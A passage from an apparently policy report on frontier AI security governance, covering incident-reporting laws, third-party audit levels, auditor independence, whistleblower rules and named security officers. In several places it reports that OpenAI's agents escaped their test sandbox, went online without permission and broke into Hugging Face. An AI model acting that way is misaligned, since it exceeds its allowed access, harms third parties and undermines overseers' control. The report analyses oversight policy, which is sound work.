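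Much of this conflict is about timing. An authority could send other developers a technical warning within a day or two without naming the company. It could publish a fuller account once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, whichever came first. Victims should be told without having to wait for the warning or the fuller account.

### Using a report against the company that filed it

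A company's lawyers will ask whether an honest report could be used against it in court. Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, but compares the provision with Europe's data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

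The state laws give developers less protection when they report. An exemption from public-records requests doesn't stop the government from using a report. In Illinois, every report goes straight to the attorney general, who also enforces the act. In New York, the office that receives reports has to consider passing them to the attorney general.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the July break-in. California's attorney general later sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported in November. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to publish less, but this case is weak support for that conclusion because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself and had every reason to find out who was responsible.

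For decades, American pilots have been able to report unintentional violations to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally doesn't penalise those who report within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme would suit near misses at AI companies, which outsiders would otherwise seldom hear about. It would be much harder to justify for a theft that endangers other people, which the company should have to report whatever the legal consequences. A law could still prevent prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them use the company's logs.

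OpenAI's June blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" and calls for enforceable consequences when companies fail to meet their reporting duties.

### Reporting the same event several times

If the theft in the example had injured someone, the developer would have had to report to at least five authorities under four sets of rules. A company listed on a US stock exchange would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding the theft was material. Pozza and colleagues describe New York's law as "another unique state standard" because its deadline differs from California's.

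The paperwork isn't a strong objection, since the state forms require a few sentences and a company could send nearly the same text to each state. The different triggers are a bigger nuisance. Lawyers have to work out under each law whether an event qualifies and when the reporting period began, while the company is still trying to expel an intruder. Business groups made similar complaints about overlap in 2024, when the federal government proposed cyber-incident rules for critical infrastructure.

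Developers could eventually file a single report, because all three states allow compliance with a federal reporting standard to be accepted in place of compliance with their own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy at the same time as the federal authorities, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits. These provisions have little effect until such a standard exists.

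### The House bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

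The bill's scope is promising because it would make a security breach reportable in its own right. It would also cover a dangerous ability a company found in testing, before anyone had misused it. In the example, the developer would have had to tell the Commerce Department by Monday 8 March, if the department's rules covered the model and the theft.

That condition matters because the department would decide, in consultation with developers and other experts, which models are covered and how serious an event must be to count. Developers understand the technical details best, but they have an interest in a high threshold. Congress could reduce the risk that the threshold is set too high by stating in the bill that theft of a covered model's weights always counts.

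One advantage of leaving the details to an agency is that the agency can change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law as hard to update and calls for federal agencies to have the power to set standards. This criticism applies especially to incidents, because California's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied the incident definition, so if California corrected it, both states would still need to correct theirs.

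### What companies have agreed to report

OpenAI's position has changed during 2026. In a June document, it supported a federal duty to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including unauthorised access to sensitive weights, but didn't specify a deadline or who should receive the reports. The document would also require companies to protect unreleased weights, yet a developer might not have to report their theft. The reporting duty might also not cover the research model that did most of the damage in July, because that model wasn't deployed.

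After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to Hugging Face. The most useful amendment for security would be to delete the words that make a theft of weights reportable only if it causes death or injury.

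Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its 15-day deadline, before the bill passed in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's Code that year, committing themselves to the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the same deadline. Meta refused to sign, so it has only the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so for the first year the commitments depended largely on the companies' good faith.

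Companies also report to one another. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can spread a warning faster than a report to a state agency, but only among members, and the public cannot check whether a company has withheld something.

Developers' conduct in 2026 is a better guide to how they will report incidents than their promises are. OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection, but took much longer to disclose some of the later cases. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when the victim already knows something is wrong, and outsiders get no such sign when a model's weights are stolen.

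## Audits and other outside checks

A developer can publish a sensible security plan and still leave a copy of its model weights on an unguarded server that outsiders can't see. Publishing a full description of its defences would help attackers. A third-party audit is a compromise in which an outside body examines non-public information about the company and publishes its conclusions.

### Three ways to check a promise

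Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that two people will approve every new copy of the model weights. A compliance audit checks whether the company kept this promise. The auditor looks in the log of copies for two approvers' names beside each one.

An assessment against a common standard checks whether a company's security promises are good enough. Under RAND's SL3, for example, a senior executive should be among the approvers. A company whose own rule doesn't call for one could follow that rule fully and still not meet the standard.

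In an attack test, often called red-teaming, hired specialists try to copy the weights without approval. They may get in by a route that neither the framework nor the standard covers, such as an automatic backup system.

Compliance audits depend on records, and auditors rarely have time to read them all. Suppose a training run produced 360 checkpoints, five of them without the required second approval, and an auditor checks the records for 30 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is about 35 percent. The auditor would have to check about 160 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Software could check all 360 records in seconds, but it can't find a copy that nobody logged, which an attack test might find.

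### From scope to follow-up

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for such audits. It warns that an audit with a narrow scope can produce findings that are correct but misleading. A company may protect its public product well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training machines and weight storage comparatively exposed. An audit of the flagship product would also miss any research models, customised versions and copies in a customer's data centre. The paper therefore proposes auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

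The auditor then needs criteria that describe what counts as sufficient evidence. For frontier AI as a whole, Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria with enough detail. For security, though, auditors can draw on existing standards and RAND's security levels.

Auditors need to interview staff as well as see documents and logs, because a written procedure doesn't show what people do when they are in a hurry. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. They should also choose their own tests and run them without the company watching, or it will learn to prepare for them.

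The company can correct factual errors in the auditor's draft findings but cannot negotiate the conclusions. The full report goes to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

Audits need follow-up because they can become outdated within weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance and the general state of security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor changes in configuration. A certificate would lapse when something important changed, instead of staying valid until the next review.

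### AAL-1 to AAL-4

Some audits can establish much more than others, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike RAND's security levels, which rate how well a company is protected, AALs rate how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions. An audit at a high AAL could therefore find that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Time and rough cost |
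|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through its programming interface; the company's written statements; a few interviews | That system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems in more depth; internal security documents, past incidents, samples of logs; staff from across the company | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
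| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of every model, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | The company's main claims are very likely true | Tampered monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | The claims hold even if the company is trying to deceive | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

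At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on the company's own statements. At AAL-2 the auditor relies on direct evidence but still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. The paper compares AAL-4 to verifying compliance with arms-control treaties and suggests that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

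Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI or could sell audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in seeing audits adopted.

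AAL-1 looks too weak to serve even as a minimum check against the theft of weights. Auditors at that level examine a system mainly through the interface that customers use, which is usually the part a developer guards best, and they learn very little about where the weights are kept. AAL-2 would cost about $1 million by the paper's rough estimate, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

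### Illinois's yearly audit and the EU's Code

Illinois has the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 qualifies at the start of 2029, and its audit duty starts on 1 April that year.

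The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements or the company's framework. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

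This is a compliance audit. The act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to compare the company's security with an outside standard or to test its systems by attacking them. It requires experience with experts in the safety of frontier models but doesn't mention security experts, so a firm might qualify without anyone experienced in breaking into networks. The act also requires general competence to do the audit, which may cover this. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

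A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty alone gives a company little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit. The company may care more about the embarrassment of having no report to publish.

The EU's Code of Practice has no yearly audit like the one in Illinois, but its security appendix lists independent outside reviews, attack exercises and rewards for people who report flaws as ways to check that a company's defences meet its Security Goal. Signatories must give the AI Office any available reports of the outside reviews, subject to confidentiality. These checks come closer than the Illinois audit to testing whether the defences would stop a thief, because the Security Goal specifies which attackers they should stop. But the Code gives companies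 more freedom to decide when they need an outside review, or whether to use an equivalent measure instead.

### Private auditors or government examiners

OpenAI supports yearly independent third-party audits of large developers, under common standards that would let one audit count in several jurisdictions. It also backed the Illinois bill, da Costa reported in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. For the most capable developers, OpenAI would add periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified, and it lists frontier model security among the first things they should examine.

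The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wants audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and OpenAI would also require independent audits. They differ more about what the auditor should check. ARI and the other signatories want the government to write binding safety standards, while OpenAI's annual audit would largely check whether a company had implemented its own framework.

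Some proposals would have the government do the checking. ARI's August blueprint (2026) would start with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once there is a market that can "resist capture". In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed placing teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. Its examples are federal supervision of big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The paper is unsigned and identifies no congressional office, so it's unclear who in Congress, if anyone, supports it.

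A resident examiner can respond to a developer's decisions as they happen. When OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that the hacking tests could continue, an on-site examiner could have objected the same day, whereas a yearly auditor would have read about the decision months later, if at all.

Stationing examiners inside a company isn't enough to make it secure, though. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. Examiners who spend years with the same engineers may also start to see things as the company does. An examiner with full access is also one more insider whom a foreign state could bribe.

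Government examiners can come under political pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. This worried people who want the body to be independent. Examiners who answer to politicians might be lenient with a favoured company or harsh with one that has fallen out with the president.

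Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes the best practical case for public examiners. In a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) notes that private assessors are useful when there is too much work for the government, which is why FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, uses them. With only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be quicker to set up and more independent. Khan also notes that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Ten examiners at each of five companies, at $400,000 each, would cost $20 million, so recruiting examiners would probably be harder than funding them.

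The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has been considering, would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme would be feasible, DLA Piper reports.

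Anthropic's position is less consistent. In June it proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed, according to Khan. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Licensing can be slow, and it could shrink an already small pool of evaluators. But without it, nobody can bar evaluators from further work for being careless or too accommodating to developers.

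| Proposal or law | Who checks | Who approves private checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois General Assembly | An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Nobody |
| OpenAI | A yearly auditor, plus technical assessors for the most capable developers | CAISI, for the technical assessors |
| FRONTIER Act | A yearly auditor, plus a verification organisation for the very largest | A licensing scheme, for the verification organisations |
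| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators | Nobody |
| ARI | Government examiners, with private verifiers helping later | The government |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Not applicable |

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for evaluation by the company, assessment by qualified third parties and, for the most advanced models, compulsory government testing before release. Such testing is valuable, but it mostly measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, so someone would still have to check where the weights are stored.

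Outright opponents of audits are harder to find. Da Costa mentions that an industry trade group opposed the Illinois bill, but the bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The more serious doubts concern who will run the audits. Khan and the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia both warn that audits could burden start-ups approaching the frontier and that industry could shape the audit standards.

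### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that this has caused recurring problems in other industries. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the following year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

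Other professions limit how much an audit firm may earn from one client, often to 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A specialist firm that audited five developers for equal fees would get 20 percent of its income from each. It would need other work to stay under the limit, or the limit would have to be higher.

Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Illinois's act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law, so the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way and let a state agency choose the auditor. Companies would pay the same amount but could no longer reward auditors for leniency. Rotation has a drawback for security, since each new auditor has to learn the systems from scratch and another group of outsiders learns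 how the defences work.

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor, and they wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

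### Finding people who can do the work

Khan argues that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist". Many people who understand the technology work or used to work for the developers, or own shares in them. The career moves listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

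Audits would require a modest number of people. If ten developers each needed one audit a year, and each audit occupied eight people for four months, the work would total 320 person-months, or about 27 full-time jobs. It would be harder to find enough people who know the subject and have no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists who hold shares take part if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees could also help with narrow technical tasks.

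The shortage is less severe for security than for other parts of AI safety, because the security industry already has penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems. Most of them know little about dangers peculiar to AI, such as training data that an attacker has altered. The lead auditor therefore has to see their findings and check that the penetration testers and the AI experts have not both missed something. Professional certification could help to show who is competent, but a certificate in ordinary IT auditing is unlikely to cover both fields.

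### Secrets in the auditor's hands

A firm that audits several developers could learn how all of them protect their model weights, which would make it an attractive place for a spy to work. Developers also worry that a shared auditor will carry ideas from one developer to another.

Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on site and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. Brundage and colleagues add that companies can issue monitored laptops or divide the work so that no one auditor sees everything. The privacy-software group OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a method that keeps both the company's model and the evaluator's tests secret, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

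Auditors can often check how a company protects its weights without seeing the weights. They need only the list of copies, the access logs and the machines' settings. The objection is therefore weaker for security audits than for audits of how a model behaves.

Tight restrictions can also protect the company from criticism. If auditors are not allowed to keep notes, they will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. A fair arrangement would keep the evidence in a sealed file on the company's premises, where the auditor and, if necessary, a regulator could consult it again.

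### Passing an audit and losing the weights

An honest, competent audit can still miss serious problems that fall outside its scope. OpenAI wrote in October that its agents had got out of their test environment "despite existing controls". An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT that spring would probably have found a reasonably well-guarded product, but it would not have covered a research model that the company never planned to release, or the sandbox where the model ran.

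A company-wide audit would have been more likely to catch the mistake. An auditor who asked which activities the company monitored could have discovered that nobody had switched on monitoring for the hacking tests. But auditors work from samples, which might not have included those tests. Even a thorough audit can't detect mistakes made after it ends.

A company can pass an audit of its own framework because the framework promised little. The remedy is to combine a yearly audit of the company's promises with an assessment against a standard that the company didn't write and regular attempts to break in. The auditor should also list what the audit left out, because a government or customer that mistakes a narrow audit for proof of good security may take risks it would have avoided without the audit.

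### Published frameworks and redactions

Outsiders can't judge whether an audit was demanding unless they know what the company promised. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen committed to doing so. Four more joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a framework. State laws now require large developers to publish frameworks.

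Some redaction is unavoidable. If a company published the exact rate at which data can leave its network, a thief would know how slowly to take it. But the company could publish its commitment and remove only the number: "We limit outgoing data to [redacted] a day and have tested this limit against a compressed copy of the weights." Readers would still know what the company had promised, and an auditor could confirm it.

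Illinois, like California, lets companies redact what they publish if they explain the redactions where they can. The permitted grounds include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and companies must keep the redacted text for five years. Khan calls similar categories in OpenAI's blueprint "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would specify what each report must contain, give a regulator the full version in confidence, and name someone to settle disputes over redactions.

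Khan also objects that OpenAI's proposed audit wouldn't test the redactions. The audit in the Illinois act would, at least on paper. It covers every requirement in the same section of the act, including the rule that redactions must be necessary, and the auditor sees the unredacted text, so the auditor could report an excessive redaction as a breach.

The company itself may then redact the audit report, and the state receives only the redacted version. DLA Piper found nothing in the act that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. The act does exempt unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. It would be simpler to let a few cleared officials read the full report at the company's offices, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

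### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about problems that an auditor would need months to find. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents going online without permission, long before anyone outside the company did. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards at AAL-4 for employees who reveal thefts or undisclosed computing.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in their frontier AI laws, while New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, according to DLA Piper. The Commons committee lists whistleblower protection and independent verification among Britain's ten gaps. OpenAI supports protecting employees who raise credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of law. Khan replies that courts would need more precise definitions of these terms to decide whether a company had retaliated unlawfully.

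The Illinois General Assembly gave its main whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who complained monthly updates. Company directors see the complaints every quarter, except those that accuse them.

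A security engineer who finds late checkpoints on an open server would struggle to show that the server creates a specific danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer could much more easily show that the company has broken the act if its framework promised to guard every copy. A detailed framework therefore protects employees better and gives auditors more to check. An employee outside the safety and security teams could still report a violation under the state's general whistleblower law.

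These rules don't protect someone who goes to the press. That is defensible for security flaws, because a newspaper story about an open server could alert a thief before the company closed it. But employees will use the official channel only if they trust it, and a drafting error in the Illinois act may weaken that trust. The act exempts employees' reports under "Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up shouldn't have to rely on that.

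Whistleblowing can also conflict with the insider-threat programmes that good security requires. Monitoring software will flag an engineer who collects logs to show the attorney general as well as one who collects them for a competitor, because the two behave in much the same way. A law that requires such monitoring should let employees gather the evidence they need for a protected report and forbid companies from using the software to identify who made the report. It should not let employees take the model weights, because an investigator would not need the weights to prove, for example, that a server was left open.

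## Named responsibility and professional qualifications

OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking tests continue on 27 June. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose penalties on companies, not on the individuals who make such decisions. Professional bodies want identifiable, competent people to answer for security as well as companies. The most insistent is BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, a British body with more than 70,000 members.

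### How the duty would work

A company would appoint one senior person to be responsible for the security of its models and give that person's name to a regulator. The company would not have to publish the name, because publishing it might help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe.

The officer would need a budget, the power to stop a training run or a test, and access to the board without going through the head of research. Without these, the officer could be blamed for a security failure but could do little to prevent it.

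A qualification would give some evidence that the officer knows the subject. Most professions require exams, several years of supervised work, registration and regular proof that the person's knowledge is current. A code of conduct would put public safety ahead of the employer's wishes, so an officer would have to refuse to sign a false report even if the employer wanted it signed. An officer who broke the code could lose their registration, and a regulator could also fine them.

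British banks already work under rules like these. Since 2016 regulators have made them assign each main responsibility to a named senior manager, and can punish a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. In 2023 the regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready for a computer migration, which had locked customers out of their accounts.

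New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the RAISE Act, requires banks and insurers to have a qualified chief information security officer. Each year that officer and the company's most senior executive must sign a statement either confirming that the company complied with the department's rules or identifying where it didn't. A similar requirement would suit frontier developers, though it's unclear whether the act lets the department impose one.

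### Medicine, engineering and financial audit

O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a September speech in Edinburgh by Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president. Logan cited the Hugging Face break-in and compared AI work with medicine, law, architecture and engineering. In those fields, she said, society learned "sometimes painfully" what happens when nobody tests expertise or holds experts accountable.

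| Field | Who must qualify | What the person answers for | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Every practising doctor | The doctor's own treatment of patients | Suspension or removal from the register |
| Engineering, for US public works | The engineer in charge | Plans that carry the engineer's seal | Loss of licence |
| Financial audit | The partner who leads the audit | The opinion on the company's accounts | Fine or ban from auditing |
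| Accounts of US listed companies | Nobody, but the chief executive and finance chief must sign | The accuracy of the reports and the state of internal controls | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false signature |

Engineering shows why a signature is useful. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, and because one of them had sealed the drawings, nobody could reasonably dispute who was responsible for the design. But many US states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, and an AI developer's security staff resemble those engineers more than engineers who design bridges.

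Medicine is a weaker comparison. Doctors learn from a large body of settled knowledge and mostly answer for their own decisions, while an AI company's security depends on hundreds of people using methods that are only a few years old. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, said in the BCS (2024) submission to a government consultation that there was no accepted baseline for securing a machine-learning model, unlike for a Windows server. Without an agreed baseline, it is hard to test people on how to secure these models.

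The rule for listed companies may be the best fit. Congress passed it in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives risk prison for signing false financial reports, so they have a good reason to question the accountants before signing, even though the rule doesn't require them to be accountants.

### The UK's 2024 consultation

Britain has the fullest record of what professional bodies want from AI security rules. From May to August 2024, the UK government sought comments through *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* on a voluntary code with 12 principles, such as training staff, tracking assets, securing suppliers and monitoring systems. It planned to turn the code into a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

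The draft covered every kind of AI, from fraud detectors to frontier models, and every organisation that builds or runs it. It addressed attacks on AI systems but not attacks by them, so it did not cover containment. The government had also considered binding rules and a certification scheme. It wanted more evidence and more international agreement before regulating, and thought industry should lead any certification.

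The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 replies, 68 percent of them from organisations. Many of these organisations were trade or membership bodies answering for their members. Of the individuals, 44 percent were security or IT professionals and 20 percent were academics. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54 percent were in the UK and 26 percent were in North America.

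Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80 percent supported the plan for a code and a standard, 11 percent opposed it and 9 percent didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. Only 45 percent thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, though the government described this as "a majority". Another 32 percent thought it didn't have enough.

These figures show that people who follow AI security broadly liked a voluntary code. They provide very little information about frontier developers, because the government didn't report how many of them replied or what they thought. A trade association with a thousand members counted as one reply, the same as a single academic. Nobody had to answer, so the sample probably leans towards people with a strong interest in the subject.

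The consultation also had no question on whether a company should have a named officer. Answers to the main question obscured some disagreement, since BCS answered "yes" to the plan but argued that the code should be mandatory. A minority of other respondents wanted binding rules too. Among the 28 respondents who explained why they disagreed with the government's analysis of the alternatives, support for mandatory requirements was "frequently cited", a label the government used for any theme that at least 15 percent of respondents raised. Here that could mean as few as five respondents.

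### BCS, ACCA and techUK

BCS wanted every company to have an accountable board member or senior manager who was a "competent, ethical, registered technical professional, preferably with chartered status". It also asked for mandatory breach reporting and quarterly reports on risk, including supplier risk. Steve Sands, who chairs its information security group, argued that a substantial part of the market will ignore a voluntary code. Nicola Martin, who chairs its software testing group, pointed out that small firms often have no in-house expert who could take the role. That is a serious problem for a code covering all AI, but a duty limited to frontier developers would avoid it because they can afford to hire an expert.

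The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has 247,000 members worldwide, took a less demanding position in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). It backed a voluntary code based on principles, arguing that AI creates too many unforeseen situations for detailed rules and that people in industry see new risks first. It wanted government to set the overall structure and keep the option of revisiting it.

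ACCA also worried that responsibility could fall between the company that develops a system and the one that runs it. It suggested that the code could draw on the ethical principles that accountants must reaffirm every year to keep their membership, including integrity, competence and confidentiality. A yearly promise is a weak safeguard unless a professional body can expel people who break it and they need membership to work, which isn't the case for security staff at an AI company.

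techUK represents employers rather than a profession, and has more than 1,000 member companies, including AI developers. Most members that contributed to its submission (techUK, 2024) saw no need for a new national code and preferred to apply existing security standards to AI.

techUK's objection to the wording was partly technical. In the language of standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A code of practice ought to contain only recommendations, techUK argued, but the draft was full of "shall", which made it a standard in all but name, without the procedures that standards bodies follow. Some members also found particular provisions too burdensome, such as one requiring developers to document attackers' likely motives and methods.

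This criticism of the drafting is fair, since a company that volunteers for a code can reasonably ask whether it may skip an item, but it is a weak argument against firm duties. Some techUK members doubted that a voluntary code would influence the companies that most needed it, and the association praised Britain's 2021 telecoms security law as an example of regulation that can change behaviour. It also noted that an earlier voluntary code, for internet-connected consumer devices, took about eight years to become law.

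### What the code and the standard kept

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, including an added one on the disposal of models and data. The code is still voluntary and still uses "shall", but the government removed fixed time limits and moved much of the detail into a separate guide. Developers must put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights. The fourth principle, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", is about people overseeing what an AI system does, whereas BCS's similar-sounding proposal is about who answers for the system's security.

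The code refers readers to the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) for the duties of senior leaders. That document is aimed at company boards in general. This gave BCS part of what it wanted.

| BCS's request | AI security code, January 2025 | Board code, April 2025 | European standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | No | No | No |
| Accountable person at the top | Only by reference to the board code | Yes, among both executive and non-executive directors | Only a remark that senior leaders have responsibilities |
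| Registered or chartered professional | No | No, but directors should train | No |
| Quarterly reports on risk | No | Yes, to the board | No |
| Mandatory breach reporting | No | No new duty | No |

ETSI turned the AI code into a specification in April 2025, with 72 provisions under the 13 principles (ETSI, 2025). In December it adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a full European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The text follows the British code closely but omits the reference to the board code. A developer can therefore meet the European standard without naming anyone as responsible for security.

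The standard asks for skills in general terms. Companies must fit security training to each person's role and should use independent testers with technical skills relevant to the companies' systems. An auditor could check whether staff had received the training but would struggle to fail a company for choosing unsuitable testers.

### New credentials and a charter

BCS now wants to build a profession around AI assurance (the checking of AI systems) and leads a consortium on it for the British government. In a BCS survey that Logan presented, four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. Logan acknowledged that the field's boundaries and career routes aren't settled yet.

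ISACA, which certifies IT auditors and security managers, has focused on what compliance will require. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'*, Shepherd (2026) reports that Erik Prusch, ISACA's chief executive, expects companies to do as much work as Sarbanes-Oxley required, but five or even ten times faster and without settled rules. Prusch was a finance chief when that law took effect. His prediction is about businesses in general and is not a proposal for frontier developers.

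ISC2, another certifying body, set up a coalition in October on how AI is changing security jobs. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, told Infosecurity Magazine that most members want ISC2 to speak up more on AI safety and security (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). The coalition will produce guides, not standards, to help employers describe and fill new jobs, and it hopes to publish the first by spring 2027. Beale said that a bank and a hospital still describe these jobs very differently, which suggests that a law requiring a particular qualification would be premature.

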